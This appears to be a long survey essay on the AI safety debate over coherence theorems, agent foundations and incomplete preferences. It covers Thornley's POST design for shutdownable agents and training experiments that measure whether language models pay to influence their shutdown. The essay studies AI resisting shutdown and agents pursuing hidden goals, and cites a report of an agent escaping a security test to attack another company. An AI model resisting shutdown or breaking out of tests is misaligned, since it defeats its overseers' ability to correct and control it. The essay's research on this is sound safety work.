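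One participant objected to arguing at this level of abstraction, noting that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more memory. Another described how a program like AlphaZero might do so by accident. If it used up the memory, the operating system might shut down other programs to free some, and the chess program would then search more deeply and win more often. Training could reinforce whatever style of search caused this, even if the chess program never represented the other programs. The first participant replied that the story depended on details of memory management that a programmer would not learn to look for from any theorem about maximizers, and that an hour reading the source code would be worth five hours of philosophy.

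### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought that Shah's critics and supporters had both focused too much on what the theorems logically imply. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argued that the theorems can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. She also disputed the inference that an agent that looks coherent is coherent. An agent whose actions fit some utility function may still have conflicting preferences, and those conflicts can change what it does later.

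She compared this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to settle the argument and drive away.

In her example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for an evening membership when it could have had one without that limit for $5. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

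Grace expected the change to make an agent less conflicted without giving it strange new goals. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes as worth fifteen. It will more likely settle on about twelve than start wanting to alternate between red and blue in some exact pattern. It will also waste less, and so pursue what it wants more effectively. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no reason, by its own preferences, to change, though an owner who has to pay more for red balls on Tuesdays may decide to change it.

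The pressure may be weak. Grace pointed out that people still give the inconsistent answers Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution and culture could have removed the habit. The summary page she wrote for AI Impacts gives four conditions that an agent would have to meet before it made itself more coherent:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may involve a relationship between all its preferences at once.
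- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- It responds by becoming coherent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was good, because each of the trades was.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The page adds that an outside party with power over the agent could make it coherent, but would mostly want the agent to share its preferences. Coherence might then add little to the explanation.

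Shah largely agreed with Grace once they had separated the step from being intelligent to having goals in some weak sense from the step from having weak goals to pursuing goals consistently. Grace had understood the coherence argument as a case for the second step, and Shah found that case reasonable, although neither knew how strong the pressure toward consistency was. Shah had been attacking the first step, which he had often heard people make. He considered it at best doubtful that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Part of the confusion came from the title of Shah's essay, which originally used "imply" instead of "entail." A commenter under Grace's post had suggested the change because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely."

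Ngo's more basic objection to Grace was that nobody could yet say what it means for a real agent to have a utility function inside it. Grace had distinguished preferences from behavior, but in a footnote she suggested identifying preferences by the outcomes that an agent's actions tend to favor, which made preferences depend on behavior again. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies on reaching zero. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have some relation to health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would learn nothing about how livers work.

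Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should allocate care using something like health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors decide whom to treat first, much as economists make good use of utilities, but his complaint was about design. He suspected that people in AI safety neglected concepts, instincts and desires partly because they thought talking about utilities was enough. If he was right, the coherence argument had affected their research by making it hard for them to see a gap in their understanding.

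### The 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's essay, apparently Yudkowsky, accused Shah of missing how the argument works in practice. The commenter imagined an agent that pays a penny for each trade as it swaps apples, bananas and cherries in a circle, and argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalize such circular strategies, as natural selection does in animals. The agent could be described as having an enormous preference for histories with circular trades, but training would "crush out" that preference. As evidence that real AIs pursue outcomes rather than such contrived preferences, the commenter cited a recent hack. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that an OpenAI agent had broken out of a security test and targeted the AI company Hugging Face.

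Another commenter answered that the case for danger has two parts. The first is that the AI cares about outcomes, and the second is that a highly capable AI of this kind will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the theorems don't establish the first part. The commenter thought the way AIs are trained was a valid argument for it, since companies already train them on outcomes. The commenter strongly expected future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but no theorem guaranteed this, and the possibility that they wouldn't seemed important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

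A third participant thought the essay's narrower point was correct, but its title was false and had misled many people. Shah had conceded in the essay that systems built to maximize reward have the familiar problems, and AI companies were now training systems to do roughly that. A defender of the title replied that Yudkowsky had defined coherence as doing well by one's own preferences, whatever they are. One can redefine it as being good at bringing about future outcomes, but then coherent agents are goal-directed by definition.

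The 2026 comment is a good argument against expecting a trained AI to resemble the twitching robot. It is less effective against preferences over histories that don't lower an agent's score in training. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot and scores it on speed, and the robot comes to avoid walking through gardens. If no delivery in training was faster through a garden, this habit never lowered the robot's score, so training did nothing to remove it. Honesty and accepting shutdown are also largely matters of how an agent acts, and whether they survive depends on what the training rewards. The comment therefore relies on facts about reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky had told his Stanford audience they could set aside in favor of utility functions.

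## 2018–2022: What the agent research needed from the theorems

In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI restated the institute's agenda in *Embedded Agency*. They released it as a hand-drawn sequence and a longer text, and substantially revised both in August 2020. They called its problems largely a reorganization of those in the 2014 agenda. In that agenda, Soares and Fallenstein had listed things that would be useful to know for aligning AI, whereas *Embedded Agency* presented the single puzzle of how an agent can reason and act well in a world that contains it.

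### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* introduces the puzzle with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. That world is too big for her to model in full, and it includes her own decisions. She can modify herself, and some of her parts may work against the others.

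Existing theory describes Alexei. AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward maximizer, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant used AIXI as a foil. They felt they understood how Alexei works, and they wanted to understand Emmy equally well. They sorted what was missing into four groups:

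- Decision theory: how an agent can compare actions when its choice is one more fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. This group includes logical uncertainty and ontology identification.
- Robust delegation: how an agent can trust a more capable successor. This group includes Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility.
- Subsystem alignment: how an agent can avoid creating parts that pursue goals of their own.

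Subsystem alignment, which was not a separate topic in 2014, brought the agenda closer to machine learning. Programmers find it easier to search for a good translation program by training than to write one. If the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the program they find may itself be searching for something, and its goal may differ from the programmers'. Taylor's 2017 account of MIRI's concerns described similar hidden subsystems.

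Demski and Garrabrant explained why testing might not expose the difference. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. The longest such wait among programs of a given length grows faster than any computable function of that length, so in the worst case no feasible amount of testing is enough. This argument applies to any program, whether or not it maximizes anything.

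### The five-and-ten problem

The decision theory group begins with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The textbook rule tells it to compare the expected utility of the two actions. But suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if it did has no answer:

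P(result | take $5) = P(result and take $5) ÷ P(take $5) = 0 ÷ 0

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*," where *x* is greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

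1. If *S* has a proof, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because a false premise implies anything.
3. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true, and the agent's theory can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, which had also obstructed the tiling agents, the theory then proves *S*.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

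Every step is valid, so the agent can't correct the error by thinking longer. Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't reliably help either. For example, an agent that almost always turns left might know that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it keeps turning left.

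Making the agent occasionally try each action at random gives it experience to learn from, but that experience may mislead it about what would happen if it chose the action deliberately. For example, an applicant for a job as a security guard might face an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single theft on a random impulse might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

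People have no trouble taking the $10, and Demski and Garrabrant weren't predicting that AIs would have trouble. They wrote that they discussed agents who know their own actions because such agents reveal a confusion about what it means to evaluate an action, even when everything else about the world is known. The expected-utility maximizer is the model that fails in this example, not a description of future machines. In *Comment on decision theory*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger likewise denied that the institute was working on decision theory to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic." He said the open problems showed gaps in the best available understanding of good reasoning.

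Demski and Garrabrant still shared Soares's view that developers with confused concepts of agency would be in a bad position to build powerful AI. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), MIRI's afterword to the sequence, argues that sometimes following curiosity instead of strategy is practical, because people who think only about strategy are more tempted to rely on "whatever shaky premises we have on hand."

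### Dutch books as a standard

*Embedded Agency* treats coherence as a standard that no real agent can fully meet. Suppose a reasoner has no time to compute whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is even, so it says 50% and accepts either side of a bet at even odds. Anyone who has already computed the digit can take the winning side and be sure to profit. Standard probability theory excludes this kind of Dutch book only because it doesn't allow for logical uncertainty.

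Demski and Garrabrant asked what makes mathematical reasoning good, if not immunity to bad bets. Garrabrant and four colleagues had given one answer in 2016 with a method called logical induction, which considers only bets that someone could find by quick computation. In this case, an argument about exploitation directly guided MIRI's mathematics by giving the researchers a test for theories of belief, which they could use without predicting that any future AI would pass it.

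*Embedded Agency* also concludes that real agents tend to fall short of coherence over time and come into conflict with their future selves. By the standard Dutch book argument, an agent must update its beliefs in the Bayesian way or its actions on Monday will partly work against its actions on Tuesday. A real agent can't update this way because it is smaller than its world, and so can't start with a full model of every way the world might be.

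Neither point contradicts Yudkowsky's weaker claim that humans won't be able to foresee an advanced AI's inconsistencies. But on his account, the textbook model describes an AI's behavior better as the AI improves, whereas Demski and Garrabrant stressed that one of the model's assumptions, the separation of agent from world, becomes less realistic as AI systems get smarter. They also reported that the existing results on how an agent can trust its successor covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers. MIRI had made progress on that problem but had not solved it for maximizers.

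### Realism about rationality

Ngo traced his doubts about this research to a broader attitude he called "realism about rationality", the view that reasoning has laws as exact as those of physics. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, dates the phrase to September 2018. In Ngo's comparison, a realist expects intelligence to resemble momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

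Ngo listed beliefs that this attitude makes natural, including that there is an ideal decision theory and that AGI will very likely be an agent. Another, closely related to the coherence argument, is that having contradictory preferences is very bad, even for someone who is good at avoiding money pumps and has no clear reason to expect harm from the contradiction.

Ngo recalled telling a friend that he could accept some contradictions among his moral intuitions. The friend compared this to accepting that 51 is prime because it seems prime, and predicted that the contradictions would break Ngo's thinking if he became far more intelligent. Ngo thought that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork, as people are. He said he was explaining his position more than arguing for it.

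Demski replied that his case for the research didn't need this realism. He doubted that there was a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because, even granting that, he was still confused about agency, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless for people that confused. In a later review of Ngo's essay, he wrote that rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but that biologists study fitness anyway. He compared MIRI to someone urging biologists to invent the theory of evolution, and its critics to people replying that biologists didn't need to know about evolution.

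Ngo found the review helpful and narrowed his objection. He accepted that researchers might discover what intelligence is, but doubted that the discovery would make much sense when extended to perfect rationality. He compared perfect rationality to "perfect fitness", which seems meaningless even to someone who understands evolution. Demski partly agreed. He said MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to fit it into the physical world, with logical induction as one step. Ngo answered that if the original idea made no sense, trying to fit it into the physical world wouldn't achieve much.

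This narrower objection weakens the coherence argument more than it weakens Demski's position. Yudkowsky predicted what advanced AIs will look like by considering what ever stronger optimization would remove, so he needed "more coherent" to keep its meaning as agents improve. Demski needed only a model whose failures were informative. Ngo's doubt about where to start still applies to Demski, but it concerns research method.

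Vanessa Kosoy rejected the contrast between exact and messy subjects. She pointed out that scientists use mathematics at every level from particle physics to economics, although models at the higher levels are less accurate or need more measured inputs. She expected a theory of intelligence to help engineers in the way complexity theory helps programmers. Complexity theory can show that no fast algorithm will handle every large case of a problem, although it doesn't supply the best algorithm.

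### Rice's cases for the research

By 2020 the participants disagreed even about what they were disagreeing about. Issa Rice, posting in June as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, set out three possible reasons for making HRAD the top priority in alignment research. With David Manheim, Rice later turned the post into a paper and added a weaker argument. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, named the four as follows:

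- Incidental utility: the research is of some use for safety, whether or not other research is more useful.
- Deconfusion: people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about agency. Becoming less confused may be enough, even without an exact theory.
- Precise specification: the research will produce a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: the research will produce a theory exact enough to tell roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

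Precise specification is a narrower goal than prediction, because a builder needs only one advanced AI that people can understand and predict. Predicting arbitrary agents requires a theory that covers all of them, including those that other people build by methods nobody understands.

Rice combined the three stronger cases into a logical formula. HRAD deserves priority if

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

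The letters stand for these claims:

- A: safety research on machine learning is not promising.
- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help to align AGI.
- C: researchers can find a precise theory.
- D: they can use that precise theory to help align AGI.
- E: they can find a precise theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

The formula shows why the debate was so hard to finish. Even if people agree that A and C are true and that B and D are false, the answer still depends entirely on E. None of the five claims is that advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer.

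Rice and Manheim found MIRI researchers and staff making the deconfusion argument, and Demski saying that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. They found nobody at MIRI arguing for prediction, though some critics seemed to attribute that aim to the institute, as in Dewey's 2017 assessment. Bensinger told Rice that deconfusion and precise specification sounded approximately right. He didn't think anyone could have a theory that predicts arbitrary agents during the critical period when AGI is new, though he hadn't checked his answer with MIRI's researchers.

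The alignment researcher John Wentworth, by contrast, mainly wanted to make predictions and expected the problem to be directly solvable. He later compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics instead, but in practice they can predict little of interest that way. Kosoy considered the aim too ambitious without restrictions on the agent's design, because analyzing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable.

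### Shah's objection about levels

Shah's main objection was to claim B. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that this works only if they can mostly ignore the layers underneath. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about circuits. Logic gates behave so predictably that engineers can build search engines many layers above them, although nobody could explain a search engine in terms of gates.

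Shah thought that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions one step away. The theory of evolution, for instance, implies that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But he saw at least two steps between MIRI's work and its intended use, from the theory to machine learning and from machine learning to AGI. If a conclusion has a 90% chance of holding at each independent step, it has an 81% chance of holding after two steps and a 59% chance after five. Shah expected, with weak confidence, that MIRI's theories would remain too imprecise to support conclusions that far away. He made an exception for conceptual work directly about AGI, such as explaining why people might not be able to simply unplug it.

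One participant answered that engineers can build on unreliable parts if they know how unreliable the parts are. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above allow for a certain number of failures. A mathematical theory of rationality might similarly come with known margins of error. Manheim made a related point about economists, who know that people aren't the rational agents of their models but can begin to estimate how wrong the models are. This makes the models more useful than realistic ones whose errors nobody can measure. Shah replied that he would be surprised if a theory of embedded rationality had useful margins of error, since theories of how trained networks generalize mostly didn't.

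The same participant suggested management theory and liberal political thought as imprecise theories that people had used to build successful companies and governments. Shah counted these as one step from theory to result. Demski instead defended the research by comparing it to computer security. A security argument doesn't need an accurate model of every attacker if it rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely. Shah answered that the assumptions must concern the system people actually build, which was again more than one step from the theory. Demski agreed that the question to settle was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to support further layers.

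Kosoy described how theory could guide practice without applying to it exactly. Researchers might prove that an algorithm too slow to use is aligned, then design a practical one that resembles it. Engineers developed deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, in this way. They modeled it on ordinary Q-learning, which provably converges on the right estimates, although nobody knew of a similar guarantee for the deep version. Shah was more optimistic about this plan because it concerns the AI that people will eventually build. The Q-learning example gives theory modest support, since it shows that an idealized method with a proof can inspire a useful one, but it doesn't show that safety would carry over.

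### What each argument requires

Rice and Manheim don't invoke a coherence theorem in any of the four arguments, so readers have to infer how each argument would depend on the claim that advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximizer.

The incidental utility case for agent research doesn't depend on the coherence theorems. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure, and an incoherent AI can have such a procedure too. Dai stopped doing this research partly because he worried that it might speed up AI more than it helped safety, a worry that doesn't depend on coherence either.

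Deconfusion research also needs nothing from the coherence theorems. It assumes that future AIs will face some of Emmy's problems, such as predicting the results of their own actions and deciding whether to trust a successor, but an agent with circular preferences faces those problems too. Ngo supported deconfusion work but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. If the coherence argument fails, his objection becomes stronger, because researchers lose one reason to begin with expected-utility agents and advanced AIs may be as inconsistent as people.

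Researchers who want to specify an agent precisely need the coherence argument only to be plausible. They can make the agent's preferences consistent when they build it from the ground up, so they don't need to predict that every AI will become coherent. But their theory must still describe the agent as it learns and improves itself. The coherence argument gives them some reason to expect this, because a consistent agent would lose by its own standards if it became inconsistent. Without the argument, they would rely more on proofs about self-modification, which MIRI had only for limited cases.

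Predicting how AIs will behave comes closest to requiring that the coherence argument be true. A theory of rational agents won't predict the behavior of a powerful AI that makes visibly irrational choices, so anyone applying it to every capable AI needs a reason to think that all of them are rational enough. Wentworth's version might still work if capable agents share some other regularity. Even if the coherence argument were true, it wouldn't be enough for prediction, because Shah had shown that any behavior fits some utility function, and the theorist would still have to discover which goal a trained network had.

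The argument that most needs the coherence theorems is therefore one that Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI making. Yudkowsky came close to it in his Stanford talk, but he was defending a general description of advanced agents, not promising a theory that would predict each one.

| Argument for the research | What it requires of the coherence argument | What it loses if the coherence argument fails |
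|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deconfusion | Nothing | One reason to start from expected-utility agents |
| Precise specification | Plausibility | A reason to expect the agent to stay consistent as it improves itself |
| Prediction | Truth, or some other regularity shared by all capable agents | The main reason to apply one theory to AIs of every design |

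## 2023–2026: Incomplete preferences and the retreat from agent foundations

Until 2023, most critics of the coherence argument accepted the theorems and disputed what followed from them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denied that such theorems exist. He went through the results that AI safety researchers had cited and found none showing that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility.

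Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

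Thornley traced the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities. In Thornley's view, Omohundro ignored completeness and so mistook the absence of circular preferences for a full ranking. An agent with no preferences about anything would avoid circular preferences without ranking its options.

### A gap between two options

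Thornley argued that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. Someone offered two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, is indifferent between them, but would prefer either pot if it had an eleventh bill. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and might still have none if a dollar were added to the egg.

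No utility function can represent a gap. If the egg, the album, and the egg with a dollar all had the same utility, the dollar would add no utility. But the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

Gaps seem to expose an agent to a simple money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent starts with A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A−. It has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

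However, the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposed that such an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has traded A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

Thornley also argued that the rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose it did require this of an agent that had turned down A and now had to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, but C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both options were therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw them would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backward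 from the last one.

In Gustafsson's stronger money pump for completeness, the agent's preferences do compel the loss. The argument relies on his principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. Once A is gone, taking A− over B therefore can't be irrational, so the irrational step must have been giving up A. Thornley replied that an argument about AI needs the different premise that advanced AIs will in fact disregard options they have turned down. An AI that follows Thornley's rule doesn't disregard them. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences avoids those too.

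The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule, under which agents with incomplete preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer. This also prevents the loss, but it can make an agent miss a gain. If the agent could trade A for B and then B for an improved A+, it would refuse the first trade and never reach the second.

### Replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the title was plainly wrong. He pointed out that theorems about voting also have assumptions that particular elections may not meet, and nobody concludes that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley answered that people could define "coherence theorem" however they liked. If the term covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, coherence theorems exist, but they don't support the first premise of the coherence argument. The dispute over the title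 is only about words, unlike the dispute over the premise, and none of the replies produced a theorem that states the premise.

Habryka also found completeness reasonable, and asked for a concrete case of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Another commenter suggested three:

- An AI might leave some options unranked because comparing everything would take too much computation.
- It might learn human values and copy their gaps.
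- Its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

The last is a doubtful example, since an AI that always takes the default seems to prefer the default.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Once this had established completeness and transitivity, he would apply the complete class theorem. Thornley replied that his own rule blocks the swaps. Yudkowsky also observed that a rock has no preferences to exploit, and asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, isn't dominated and can't be viewed as Bayesian. That is a reasonable question about what people are likely to build, but it doesn't repair the proof.

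Several commenters argued that the preferences of Thornley's agent would look complete to an observer. It trades A for B and then refuses A−, just as an agent would if it valued A and B equally and A− less. Thornley responded that the coherence argument can't rely on behavior alone. As with the taxi rides, whether a circle of trades is wasteful depends on what the agent's preferences are about, and once that is settled, an observer can detect gaps in its preferences. For example, the agent refuses A− after turning down A, but a copy that was never offered A might take either A− or B.

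A harder objection concerns agents that don't know which trades they will be offered. Suppose an agent judges outcomes by two standards and prefers one outcome to another only if it does better on both. A coin toss will decide which of two trades it is offered. One would change its scores by +3 and −1, and the other by −1 and +3. The agent has no preference between accepting and refusing either trade. But refusing both would be worse by both standards than accepting both, because accepting raises each score by 1 on average while refusing leaves the scores the same.

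A commenter argued that an agent facing many such chances has to complete its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. In this example, giving the two standards equal weight would be enough. Thornley answered that chance can leave any agent, even one with complete preferences, with something worse than it would have got by choosing differently. That is true of bad luck, but here the plan of refusing is already worse before the toss. The agent could instead adopt a good plan at the start and stick to it without changing its preferences, but over that set of choices it would act much like one with complete preferences. Another commenter described such agents as picking a utility function at random and then following it.

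Wentworth himself came to argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, and Sami Petersen replied by describing how an agent can have such preferences and avoid those strategies. The exchange suggests that circumstances may encourage rather than require complete preferences, much as Grace had described coherence in general. The encouragement is stronger the more often an agent can gain by trading one standard off against another.

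### Wentworth's search for a better theorem

Wentworth thought some of Thornley's arguments were slightly off, but he agreed with a related claim, that none of the classic theorems assumes an agent is powerful and concludes that it maximizes expected utility. He wrote that to prove something like that, researchers would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent.

One of his favorite existing results starts with an agent that has a fixed utility function and might be in any of several possible worlds. Suppose no available option would do better in one world without doing worse in another. The rates at which the agent could trade utility in one world for utility in another can then be read as its probabilities for those worlds. A commenter pointed out a missing assumption, using a $1 bet on a coin that pays $3 to a winner:

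| Choice | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | +2 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |

Neither bet dominates passing, since each could lose a dollar. Yet passing is never the best choice, whatever probability *p* the agent gives to heads. The bets are worth 3*p* − 1 and 2 − 3*p*, which add up to 1, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more. The result holds if the agent can also choose at random, because betting on heads or tails with equal probability has an expected gain of 0.5 however the coin lands, which dominates passing.

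This argument derives probabilities from a utility function that the agent already has, so it does not support completeness. Wentworth hoped for a theorem about agents that affect distant parts of the world. He had argued that pushing the world into a relatively small set of states is equivalent to maximizing some utility function, and he thought this result was likely to be one component of such a theorem. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, which were the subject of Yudkowsky's practical claim.

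### From the missing axiom to a shutdown design

Thornley suggested that AI safety researchers hadn't considered incomplete preferences as a way to make AIs accept shutdown, plausibly because they mistakenly believed that the coherence theorems ruled such agents out. An appendix to his post quotes Yudkowsky complaining in 2021 about people who studied the problem within the expected-utility framework and, when their attempts failed, announced that they would simply build a good optimizer without explicit expected utilities. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they hadn't understood why the framework applied. The theorems didn't discourage everyone, since Wentworth had written about agents with incomplete preferences before Thornley did.

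Thornley worked on the shutdown problem from MIRI's 2015 paper, leaving aside the paper's wider demands that an agent be honest and repair broken safety equipment. In 2024 he proved a theorem about why the problem is difficult, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out. In the theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, including transitivity and backward reasoning, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

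The agent must therefore have no preference between the two. Exact indifference would meet this requirement, and both Armstrong's method and MIRI's compensated utility function aimed for it. But a small change to either option can break indifference, as with the two pots of bills, so the compensation has to change whenever the agent's prospects do. A preferential gap can remain when those prospects improve, as the gap between the egg and the album remains despite an extra dollar.

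In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) bases an agent design on this difference. The agent has Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of the agent's operation and its length is the time until shutdown. For example, the agent prefers ten coins in five steps to nine in five steps, but has no preference between ten coins in five steps and one coin in two steps.

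Thornley proved that POST, together with other conditions, leads the agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to being shut down early and to continuing, whatever the real odds. Its work is worth 1 if it is shut down early and 10 if it continues, so leaving its programmers alone scores (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. Distracting them would reduce that value by 1 in either case, so it scores (0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The agent therefore leaves them alone, even if distracting them would cut the real chance that they press the shutdown button from 40% to 10%.

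The design gives up very little of the expected-utility framework. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent can satisfy all the axioms and maximize expected utility without restriction. Its preferences are incomplete only between trajectories of different lengths, where complete preferences would give it a reason to care about the shutdown button. If the agent later completed its preferences, it would be willing to trade off trajectory length against other things it values, and so would have a reason to interfere with the button.

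*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it learns about from signals. The paper pairs every act with a shutdown instruction, and the machine's preferences about tasks and about shutting down shouldn't depend on each other. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another, which means giving up the continuity axiom. For example, a robot that put Asimov's first law strictly above obedience would violate continuity.

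### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training would work against this design, because an agent rewarded for every coin will learn to prolong its runs if longer runs offer more coins. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore tried a different reward. Their agents moved around small grid worlds, collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown.

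Their reward depends on how close the agent comes to the best possible result for the run length it chose, and it shrinks when the agent repeats a length from earlier runs. In a simple version, each repetition cuts the reward by a tenth. An agent that collects all the coins it can in two runs gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if the runs have the same length, and 1 + 1 = 2 if they differ. Because the agent can't remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing at random.

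The researchers scored the agents on two measures. If P(*l*) is the agent's chance of a run of length *l*, then:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ the most an agent could expect at length *l*)

Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each length. The agents learned to score well on both measures. Random choice is a sign that the agent lacks a preference between lengths. Thornley and his co-authors hope that a more capable agent without such a preference won't spend resources on hastening or delaying its shutdown.

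Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents that had to cope with unfamiliar grids, and to language models. On test grids, the grid-world agents scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers then gave the language models a kind of choice they hadn't met in training, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred. In the April version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues reported these changes after training:

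| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

After training, influencing shutdown was almost never the likeliest answer (second column), but Qwen's average probability of choosing it was still 30% (first column). The LessWrong post *Towards shutdownable agents* compares four language models with models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower in the four models, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where there was little to gain from it. This is early evidence that the training generalizes, but the models were answering short prompts, not pursuing long projects that a shutdown would have ruined.

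Thorstad objects that the design costs too much. Suppose an agent can collect at most one coin in two steps, or ten coins if it presses the button and continues for five:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues for five steps | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Stops after two or five steps with equal chance | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

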